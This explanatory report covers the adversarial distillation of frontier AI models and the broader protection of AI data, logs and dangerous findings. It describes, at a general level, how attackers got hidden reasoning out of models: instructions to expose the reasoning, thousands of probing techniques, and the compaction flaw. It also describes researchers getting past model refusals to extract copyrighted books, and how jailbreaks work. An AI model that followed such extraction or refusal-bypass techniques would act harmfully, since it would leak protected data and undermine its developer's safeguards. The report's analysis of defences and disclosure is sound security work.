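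Five of the six companies, all except StepFun, are also on Anthropic's September list, which also includes Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap gives Anthropic's account some support, but perhaps less than it seems to, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. SCSP, an American think tank, warns in its study *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the published counts of exchanges are the provider's own allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

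The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models R1 and V3. These include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but the period they give is still too early for some of the American models they list. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, though it does not refute the broader accusation.

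DeepSeek had already denied an earlier version of the charge. In replies to referees published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the web text used to train R1's base model would have included some AI-written material. SCSP also notes that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about supplying chips.

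The Chinese government responded by threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

### How hidden reasoning got out

Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request telling Claude to write its reasoning as part of the visible answer. Another developer sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the developer then used the few techniques that had worked in a larger campaign.

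Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn its coded references back into full reasoning traces. The people behind the July campaign against OpenAI also got around the encryption without breaking it. OpenAI said that they had manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning, and had not broken into a database or reached stored conversations.

In August, "Stolen Thoughts" showed that an outsider could recover the text of a leading model's encrypted reasoning by giving it to a weaker model from the same developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all vulnerable. OpenAI responded with measures to stop one model from reading another's reasoning, but it missed one way of doing this.

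A flaw in compaction, a feature that compresses a long conversation into an encrypted item so that the model can continue it, let outsiders read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's frontier models. Xint, a firm that looks for software flaws, found that reasoning from one OpenAI model could pass through compaction to another, which would return it in readable form. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Xint found the flaw in August. OpenAI fixed it on 23 October and paid a $6,000 reward, and Xint published its findings three days later.

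Xint argued that a competitor could have used the flaw to distil OpenAI's models at scale, but it did not report training a model on the text it extracted. The flaw therefore shows that the text was accessible, but evidence of its value has to come from the developers' own experiments with student models. The flaw also shows how easily a new feature can undo an older protection. Compaction was meant to make long conversations work, but it also handled reasoning, and whoever added the August measures had to remember that.

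### Account checks, pattern detection and altered answers

Many defences start by looking for suspicious accounts. The three US agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions used far more than one person plausibly could. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Few human customers use an account this heavily, although a company's automated software might.

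Banning accounts one by one achieves little, because a proxy service can open more. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban those accounts together. It can also require users to verify their identity.

Developers also look for patterns in requests. A single request for a carefully reasoned data analysis is normal, but tens of thousands of near-identical ones from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. Anthropic uses classifiers (models that sort requests into types) to detect attempts to extract reasoning. These reportedly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests by mistake. On a service with 100 million requests a day, that could still mean up to 100,000 mistakes daily.

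A third approach is to change what customers receive or can do. Anthropic summarises the reasoning and no longer lets newly created developer accounts edit the part of a conversation that comes before the reasoning, because attackers had used such edits to make Claude reveal it. Anthropic's older models also cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. According to O'Shei, OpenAI drops the hidden reasoning if someone edits an earlier message, and checks whether what the model sends to outside software tools contains reasoning.

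Researchers have also altered the reasoning itself. A model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that shifts those choices towards tokens that would make the trace less useful to a student model, with the aim of preserving the original model's performance. The method uses a stand-in student to estimate which tokens those are.

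The three agencies similarly recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This is riskier than a ban if the suspicion is wrong, because an innocent customer might get worse answers and never find out why. The agencies also say that distillers try to detect such countermeasures by testing the quality of the answers they collect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats detectability as part of the design problem.

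### Does a 90 to 99% reduction solve the problem?

Anthropic reported its most encouraging result so far in October 2026. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data, measured, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), by "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers."

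The measure therefore counts only reasoning text, not final answers or summaries, which also have some value for training. It includes only extraction that Anthropic detects. If the new defences pushed some distillers into methods that Anthropic has not yet noticed, the figure would overstate how well the defences worked.

It also reveals little about conversations that are sold elsewhere. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who had got them from applications and routing services between users and Claude. The original requests may have come from people doing ordinary work, so they need not have looked suspicious. Summaries make these transcripts less useful but do not stop their sale.

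A large percentage reduction can still leave a lot of data. If Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day fell by 99%, Alibaba would still collect up to 30,000 a day. At that rate, it could gather 800,000 examples, the number that DeepSeek used for its small models, in about four weeks. This comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure covers reasoning tokens from all distillers, not exchanges by one company. But leading models change every few months, so a distiller that needs a month for a dataset could still keep up.

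OpenAI instead measured how often attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded. In its internal tests, O'Shei reports, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a very large improvement against the attacks its testers thought to include, but the compaction flaw shows that outsiders may think of others. Neither company's figure measures how good a student model someone could still train, which is what matters most.

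The defences cost money as well. Anthropic said publicly that it had given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away distillers, who would have paid for trillions of tokens. Some honest developers have had to change their software. Since 24 September, customers have again had to pay for requests that a sufficiently accurate safeguard blocks. O'Shei objects that users also lose a way to supervise their AI agents, since an agent's reasoning is often the first sign that it is going wrong.

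If only one developer accepts these drawbacks, the copying may just move to other models. Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and a leading model from another American company. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff chose these because they thought the safeguards were weaker. This is a good argument for developers to share information with each other, as Anthropic and the agencies both want.

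### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary competition?

People disagree about what to call these campaigns, partly because each one involves several different acts. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, described them as "theft via distillation", and an article in Just Security that quotes him urges the US government to respond with escalating legal measures. The word "theft" fits some of the methods well. Anthropic says that proxy services used stolen credit cards and stolen access keys, which is wrong whatever the buyer does with the answers.

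Other cases look more like a breach of contract. A customer might pay for an account and train a competing model on the answers. The developer agreed to send those answers, but its terms forbid using them this way. The Frontier Model Forum says that adversarial distillation often involves breaking terms of use or a licence, but some cases may not. A company that buys old transcripts, for instance, may never have agreed to the terms.

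At least some of this is also arguably ordinary competition. Companies routinely study rival products, and distillation is a standard technique. American developers trained their own models on books, articles and websites, mostly without asking the writers, which weakens their objection to others learning from published output. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

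SCSP considers distillation acceptable when the teacher model's developer permits it, and is concerned with systematic copying through deception or evasion of access controls. This distinction settles the clearest cases. A developer that distils its own model has done nothing wrong, and using thousands of false identities to copy another developer's model is hard to defend as normal competition. The distinction is less helpful with second-hand transcripts, where the buyer may have deceived nobody and the users who wrote the prompts may not know about the sale.

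Anthropic and OpenAI also present distillation as a safety problem, which it would be even if it were legal. Anthropic says its research found that a student model can help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument, but it could still be right. Other researchers could test it by distilling an open model.

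### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The three US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. Anthropic makes a weaker claim, that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The companies have a strong motive to distill, because copying a teacher's answers takes much less computing than discovering the same abilities by trial and error. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from another American think tank, describes a large and growing shortage of computing power in China, which it attributes to export controls on chips and chip-making equipment.

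The timing fits the agencies' claim rather poorly. SCSP compares the two countries' best models on an index that combines more than 50 tests, with scores read approximately from a chart:

| Date | American lead, in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 |
| January 2025 | About 3 |
| November 2025 | About 9 |
| Later comparison (Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 5 |

China did most of its catching up before January 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", and nearly all the exchanges Anthropic has counted took place later. The gap grew during most of 2025, when the agencies say several companies were distilling heavily.

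Earlier distillation may have gone unrecorded. Just Security notes that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. The index also jumps when someone releases a model, so a gap measured in one month can be misleading. But SCSP itself says the benchmark scores cannot separate distillation from China's own engineering, and that some of the engineering gains are real.

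The evidence is better for particular models. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which then scored within five points of Fable 5. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning in three generations of its Qwen models. If these accounts are accurate, distillation probably helped all these models. Anthropic's experiments suggest that distillation can help a lot even with far fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

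To find out how much the harvested data helped, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the data and once without. Only the Chinese developers could do that with their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result. The new defences may provide a cruder test. If distillation is central to the Chinese developers' progress, and the defences work as well as Anthropic and OpenAI say, the developers' next models should fall noticeably further behind, though a reduced supply of chips could have the same effect.

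## Which training data, test sets and user conversations need protection?

The transcripts that SenseTime bought were training data to the company and private conversations to the people who had written the prompts. The word "data" covers both, which makes it easy to protect one and forget the other. Four kinds of data need separate treatment:

- training datasets, with the recipes for choosing and cleaning them
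- graded tasks and expert-written examples, which developers often buy from contractors
- held-out test sets, which give meaningful scores only while they stay out of training
- users' conversations with the model

A stolen training set or graded task mostly helps the developer's competitors. A leaked test set misleads anyone who relies on its scores, and a leaked conversation can harm a user who has no stake in the AI industry.

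### Where ordinary data security is enough

Sherman, in his brief for the Atlantic Council, describes AI data as a supply chain because it passes between web archives, contractors, cloud companies, developers and customers. He lists seven components, from training data to connecting software, so that policymakers don't protect only the one getting the most attention. He argues that this narrow focus has already produced contradictory policy. When attention was on training data, many policy papers and lobbyists called for weak privacy laws so that the United States could beat China. Now that attention has moved to model weights, some of the rules they opposed look useful because they would help protect weights from theft.

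Sherman suggests choosing protections according to whether data is stored, being transferred or in use. A training set stored on a server needs encryption, access limits and perhaps an offline copy. A test set being sent to a cloud service needs encryption, and data in use also needs managed accounts and monitoring. US standards already describe all these measures. In one of his examples, a government agency runs its own test questions through a private company's model without encrypting them properly, and a foreign intelligence service intercepts them. The agency could have prevented this with security measures that aren't specific to AI.

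These measures do not stop poisoning, because an attacker can plant bad examples on a website before the developer copies it, so developers also need filters that examine the content. Sherman advises them to investigate suppliers much as banks investigate customers, by asking who owns the company, who might put pressure on it, and how well it protects its own systems.

His list has no separate entry for users' conversations or graded tasks. Conversations appear only as traffic through the connecting software, and graded tasks would presumably count as training data. A developer working through the list could easily overlook both.

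### Training datasets and their recipes

The data mix for Olmo's main training run contained roughly 6 trillion tokens. At four bytes each, that is about 24 terabytes, which would take six years to copy at 1 megabit per second. But a thief may not need to copy the text. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, gives away an archive of more than 250 billion web pages, so someone with the list of sources, the filters and the proportions could rebuild much of a web dataset. That recipe is short and as hard to keep secret as any other training method. Private, licensed or specially written material is much harder to rebuild, so a developer that cannot protect everything equally should probably protect that material first.

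A leak would also show outsiders what the developer trained on. Authors might find their books in the data, and patients might find their medical details. An attacker could see which websites the developer relies on and try to plant poisoned text on them. A developer therefore has reasons to hide even a dataset made entirely of public pages, though the authors and patients might reasonably prefer to know that their information was used.

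### Graded tasks and the contractors who write them

A graded programming task might consist of a faulty program, a description of the fault, and tests that the repaired program must pass. A competitor who steals such tasks can use them immediately to train its own model. The tasks also reveal a developer's plans, since one that orders thousands of tax law problems is probably working on a product for accountants. If the solutions reach the public web, later models may memorize them, and the tasks will then be of little use for training those models.

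Developers need specialists to write the harder tasks and often hire them through contractors such as Mercor. The contractor then holds both the developers' unpublished work and its workers' personal records.

The tampered LiteLLM library gave an intruder access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March 2026, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers. The company confirmed that the intruder had downloaded personal information. Mercor (2026) said in a public update that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. It did not say how many people were affected, but even 1% would be almost 50,000.

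Bindley (2026) reported in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* that workers had filed at least seven class actions by late April. They alleged that the Mercor breach had exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor denies the claims, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. If facial biometric data was exposed, the harm could last a long time, because people can't change their faces the way they change passwords.

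It is less clear what Mercor's customers lost. Nolan reported that Lapsus$ had published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor called the impact on customer information "very limited", because many customers run the work on their own platforms. This wording suggests some customer information leaked, but Mercor shared the details only with the customers concerned. The reports of stolen datasets therefore remain unconfirmed.

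Teiss reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security review, which is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. By July, Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). A contractor can apparently lose a major customer over security and still attract investors, so developers probably cannot rely on market pressure alone to make their suppliers careful.

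Contractors can also leak information without being hacked. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, another large contractor, had left project documents for customers including Google, Meta and xAI online, where anyone with the link could open them.

Contractors also tend to work for several rival developers. Mercor now hopes to win Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Mercor can keep each customer's files on separate systems, but an expert who has written physics problems for one developer will remember them when another developer asks for something similar.

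RAND's list of baseline controls includes rigorously vetting data vendors and giving people access only to the data they need. Developers can go further by making contractors' staff work on the developer's own platform, so that the tasks never reach the contractor's servers. If Mercor's account is right, this protected many of its customers. But it also gives many outsiders accounts on the developer's systems. The contractors who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission exploited a flaw in this kind of access.

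### Test questions that have to stay out of training

A model that has trained on the questions in a test can score well by remembering the answers. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model can really solve 60% of them. If 100 of the questions leak with their answers, and the model memorises them, it will get those 100 right and solve 60% of the other 400:

100 + 240 = 340 correct answers, or 68%

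An eight-point improvement can easily change which of two leading models looks better. This can happen without anyone cheating, for example when a student posts some of the test questions on a forum and a developer's crawler copies the page along with millions of others.

If a test question leaks, its replacement may be easier or harder, so the people who run the test have to retest older models before they can compare scores. They may also not know about the leak, since a high score could mean that the model has improved.

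One simple precaution is to put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of a test set. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests that Google and many outside researchers published in 2022, used one. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove any document containing it. After training, a tester can also check whether the model can complete the string. A model is very unlikely to guess the string by chance, so success is good evidence that its training data included at least one of the files.

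Marker strings work only if developers cooperate and copies of the test keep the string. A translation, a screenshot or a question retyped from memory will not contain it. A model may also learn the answers without memorising the string, so its failure to complete the string is weak evidence that it never saw the test. A developer that wanted to cheat could search for the string to find the test.

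Keeping test questions secret protects them better, but the tester still has to show them to the model. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, every test sends the developer a copy of the questions. The tester can ask the developer to promise not to keep them, or use new questions each time, but that soon becomes expensive when experts have to write the questions.

Isolated processing could solve this problem. The developer would supply the model in encrypted form, the tester would supply the questions, and the test would run inside the protected hardware used for confidential computing. The developer would see the score but not the questions, and the tester would never see the weights. But the developer would have another copy of its weights to protect, and both sides would find it harder to investigate a strange result. For most tests, a contract and a regular supply of new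 questions are probably enough.

### Do the weights contain the training data?

Protecting the original files may not be enough, because a model can retain parts of them. *Memorisation* means that someone could reconstruct specific training data by examining the model in any way. *Extraction* is narrower and means getting the model to reproduce the data in its output. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains this distinction and adds that models memorise some, but not all, of their training data.

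*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether books could be extracted from commercial models, which have safeguards against it. The researchers tried 13 books on four models in August and September 2025. Eleven were still under copyright in the United States. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, so the researchers used a known technique to get around the refusals.

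They then compared the output with the real book. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched almost exactly and came in the right order, so that common phrases would not inflate the result. The table gives the best result for each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around refusals? |
|---|---|---|
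| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and it refused to continue after the first chapter |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and usually reported the most successful run. They also mostly chose books that an earlier study had found an open model had highly memorised. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced nearly all of four books, two of them under copyright.

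All four models are now old, and the study provides little evidence about their successors. It does show that safeguards on a commercial service did not reliably prevent extraction. Someone with the weights could extract more. Ahmed and colleagues note that researchers had already reproduced the same Harry Potter book almost exactly from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, because they could control how it chose each word. Stealing a model's weights may therefore also expose some of its training data.

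### Does this apply to personal details?

A famous novel is an unusual case because many copies and quotations of it exist online. Most people's phone numbers appear on far fewer pages.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that earlier research has overstated the danger to personal details. They tested three models in 32 languages, using a public training set so they could check what the models were trained on. Given the 100 tokens that preceded a detail in the training data, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers.

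Many of these successes came from clues in the prompt rather than memorization. An email address is easy to guess from a person's name and employer, and some prompts contained a fax number that differed from the phone number by only a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with few such clues, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language. They also asked the models for lists of addresses and numbers without naming anyone, and found very little real data.

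This is reassuring about an ordinary person's email address, but the largest model Luo and colleagues tested had only 13 billion weights, and frontier models are much larger. Earlier studies they review found that larger models memorise more, and that passages repeated more often in training are more likely to be memorised. The tests also covered contact details, which follow standard formats, but not the stories people tell about their health or families.

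A company that trains an existing model further on its own records may face a greater risk. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that such training made models more confident in predicting personal details. It also increased the number of details the researchers could extract from models with fewer than 4 billion weights, but did not consistently do so for models with 8 to 12 billion, which revealed more before it. Longer prompts generally extracted more details from the further-trained models, although Luo and colleagues' work suggests this could be partly because longer prompts contain more clues.

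### When does a model count as anonymous?

In Europe, the answer affects how a company may use its model, because data protection law applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the law consistent across Europe, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered that it is not. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

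1. that someone could extract personal data about the people whose data the developer used to train the model
2. that someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident

The opinion uses the word "insignificant" for "very unlikely" and gives no numerical threshold. National authorities must decide case by case, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer can support its claim by documenting how it limited the personal data it collected, made people harder to identify, and tested the model against attacks.

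This approach is sensible but makes the answer hard to predict. An extraction rate of 1.08% might look insignificant to one authority and worrying to another, especially if most of the successes were guesses. The answer could also change when a researcher publishes a better attack, even if the model stays the same. A developer that wants to rely on anonymity would have to keep testing, and should probably treat its weights as personal data until it has good evidence that they are not.

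### Removing duplicates and adding noise

Deleting repeated text is the simplest way to reduce memorisation. In work first published in 2021, Katherine Lee and colleagues found a single 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used web dataset. They reported that models trained without the duplicates produced memorised text about ten times less often. Comparing documents takes some computing, but it leaves the developer with less text to train on.

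Deciding what counts as a duplicate is difficult. Two web pages can differ in every sentence and still contain the same person's address. Developers also repeat some high-quality text on purpose to improve the model, and stopping would lose part of that benefit.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much the outcome of training can depend on any one record. Suppose that *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ by a single record, and that *M* is the training method, which includes some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models:

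Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Here Pr means probability, and e is about 2.72. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger privacy guarantee, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε does not hold.

If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105. Ignoring δ, an outcome that had a 1% chance without someone's record could have at most a 1.105% chance with it. An attacker would learn almost nothing about whether the record was there. If ε is 2, the same chance could rise from 1% to about 7.4%, which is a much weaker guarantee.

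To train a model with differential privacy, the developer calculates how each training example would change the weights, limits the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total before updating the model. A single example then cannot leave a clear trace. The noise also hides useful patterns, so the model learns less from the same data, and the developer has to spend more on computing to recover part of the loss. In 2025 Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, with an ε of at most 2. It was roughly as useful as models that other developers had trained without differential privacy about five years earlier, a gap that few companies would accept in their main product.

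The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If someone's phone number appears in ten of these, removing it changes ten records, which multiplies ε by ten. With an ε of 2 for one record, the limit on how much the probability can rise goes from a factor of 7.4 to nearly 500 million, which is too high to be useful. Differential privacy therefore works best after the developer has removed duplicates. It seems more practical for a small model trained on hospital records, where each patient can count as one record, than for a frontier model trained on the web.

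### Why conversation logs are a new kind of record

People usually type only a few words into a search engine, but they often explain their whole situation to a chatbot. They describe symptoms, draft resignation letters, paste in contracts and ask follow-up questions. The log also contains the model's replies, which may make explicit what the user only hinted at. Much of this may concern people who never agreed to the chatbot's terms, such as a colleague whose email the user pasted in.

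Some of the data comes from people who have never used the service. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) covers a lawsuit over one of the October intrusions at Fireworks. A former Uber driver alleges that an intruder used compromised credentials to reach storage that Fireworks managed, where there were images of drivers' licences and information extracted from them. Drivers had uploaded the images to Uber to prove who they were, and may never have heard of Fireworks.

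Developers want to keep conversations to improve their models, investigate misuse and let users return to earlier chats. Outside staff may read some of them. Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

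Conversation logs can also become evidence, as happened when the New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The newspaper alleged that OpenAI's models reproduced its articles, and stored conversations could show whether they did.

On 13 May 2025 Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Court Orders OpenAI to Retain All Output Log Data*, the order applied even where OpenAI had promised users it would delete the data, or privacy law required deletion. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and outputs to paying customers of OpenAI's API. OpenAI had previously deleted these after 30 days. The order did not affect data that OpenAI had never stored.

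OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Willison (2025) reported that logs already saved remained accessible and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the newspaper had flagged. Someone who deleted a chat that summer therefore could not be sure it was gone.

The publishers also wanted to read some of the logs. They first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). The sample came from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024 and excluded those of business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

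OpenAI later objected to handing over the whole sample. It argued that 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones. It proposed to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work and produce only those. Wang rejected this, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing books and articles.

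Each side had a reasonable argument. If OpenAI had chosen the conversations, the publishers would have had to trust their opponent's search. A random sample also shows how often copying occurs, unlike a selection of suspicious cases. But nearly all the users in the sample had no part in the dispute and probably did not expect a newspaper's lawyers to receive their chats.

The court relied partly on de-identification, with OpenAI first removing identifying details. This reduces the risk but cannot eliminate it, because a person's story may identify them even without a name. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and New York Times reporters identified one woman from hers. A long conversation often reveals more than a list of searches.

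### How long should a developer keep conversations?

Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business. Keeping logs for less time would limit what a thief or a court could obtain. If traffic is steady, a service that deletes logs after 30 days holds less than 3% of what it would hold if it kept them for three years. Shorter retention is also fairly cheap because the developer saves on storage, but users lose their history unless they can choose to keep it.

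The greater harm from deleting logs after 30 days is to security. Several of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 ran for weeks or months, and the company had to connect requests from thousands of accounts to find them. With only 30 days of logs, an investigator would see just the end of a longer campaign. Developers could compromise by keeping suspicious conversations for longer and deleting the rest, but some attacks look harmless until someone compares many accounts. Alternatively, they could keep only statistics, such as how many requests each account sent and when. These would help detect attacks and reveal much less about what people wrote.

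For the conversations that remain, RAND's recommended baseline controls include processing data inside a secure enclave, which makes the data harder for administrators or intruders to read. An automatic classifier inside the enclave could still look for misuse. But a person would have to read some of the flagged conversations to find the classifier's mistakes, so the developer would need rules about who may open them and a record of each time someone does.

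## When are test results and AI discoveries too dangerous to publish?

A leaked conversation mostly harms the people it mentions, but a leaked weapon recipe, or a way to break the encryption that banks use, could harm millions of people who have never used the model that produced it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) calls this kind of danger an information hazard, which it defines as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it.

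Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, described several types of exceptions to the common presumption that knowledge is good and worth spreading. A data hazard is specific data that could cause harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous even without details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to dangerous ideas or data, even if they are already public.

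A developer that cuts the details from a report removes only the data hazard. If a company announced that its model had found a way to make a nerve agent from household goods but left out the method, readers would still learn that a method exists and that a model can find it.

Creating a new information hazard used to take rare expertise, but AI developers now do it in the ordinary course of their work. Before a release, testers deliberately ask the model for the most dangerous help it can give and record its answers. Models have also begun to make discoveries. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two new attacks on encryption methods that Claude Mythos Preview developed for about $100,000 each. The researcher who supervised the work on one of them was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography. A criminal syndicate with RAND's OC3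 budget of $1 million and access to a comparable model could pay for about ten such searches.

### What a test result gives away

The report on a dangerous-capability test may contain the model's answers, the graders' notes, and how the testers got the model to perform. The answers are obviously dangerous, but the graders' notes may be more dangerous. If an expert writes that a recipe would fail because of one step, a reader learns what to fix. The Apertus tests produced incomplete weapon recipes, and an exact account of what was missing could have helped an attacker more than the recipes themselves.

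Testing methods can also be sensitive. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against AES, a widely used cipher, it did not seriously try because it judged the task impossible. A researcher told it that models tend to assume this and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas, and found one some days later. Anthropic published the prompts and the model's reasoning. This did little harm, since nobody can carry out the resulting attack in practice. But the method of persuading a model to attempt a hard problem is not specific to AES, and it can be described in one sentence.

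A finding can help attackers even if it is published without technical details. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software it was pointed at. Criminals and rival developers learned that this was possible and that the model's weights were worth stealing, but people who run software also learned that they should prepare. If Anthropic had kept quiet, defenders would not have had that warning, and rivals would probably soon have learned the same thing from their own models.

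For most tests, it therefore seems reasonable to publish the conclusion and restrict the answers and graders' notes to people who need them, such as outside evaluators. Methods are harder to decide about, because other researchers cannot check a conclusion without them. Anthropic and academics at three universities released CryptanalysisBench, a public collection of ciphers for measuring how well models attack them. It should help researchers track a dangerous ability, but an attacker could use it to choose a model.

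### Weaknesses in a model's safeguards

A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. It may get the model to provide weapon instructions even though the jailbreak itself contains none. GitLab gives a password the same classification as whatever it protects. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak that reliably defeats a model's biological safeguards is about as sensitive as the most dangerous answer it can elicit.

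Unlike most software makers, AI developers can fix a model that runs on their own servers for every customer at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. This is why Xint could safely publish the compaction flaw only days after OpenAI fixed it.

Many jailbreaks are harder to fix than ordinary software bugs because they exploit what the model has learned, not a mistake in one piece of code. Training the model to resist one wording may leave many others that still work. Some jailbreaks also work on several companies' models. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used open models to compute nonsensical-looking strings of text that made the models answer harmful requests, and some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots. The researchers warned the developers before publishing. The developers could block those strings, but it was harder to block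 the method for producing new ones. The developer of an open model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Testers' records of successful attacks can save an attacker much searching. The distiller that tried over 12,000 techniques on Claude, for example, would have needed only a list of the few that worked. A developer can instead disclose that a safeguard has a weakness without publishing the prompt that exploits it. This gives customers some warning, though it may also encourage a persistent attacker.

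### Reporting software flaws before publishing them

Security researchers have a standard procedure for flaws in software, called coordinated disclosure:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software.
2. The two sides agree when the finder will publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, normally allows 90 days.
3. The maintainers check the report, write a repair and release it.
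4. The finder publishes the details, ideally once most users have installed the repair.

Without a deadline, a maintainer could ignore the report, and users would stay exposed to anyone else who found the flaw.

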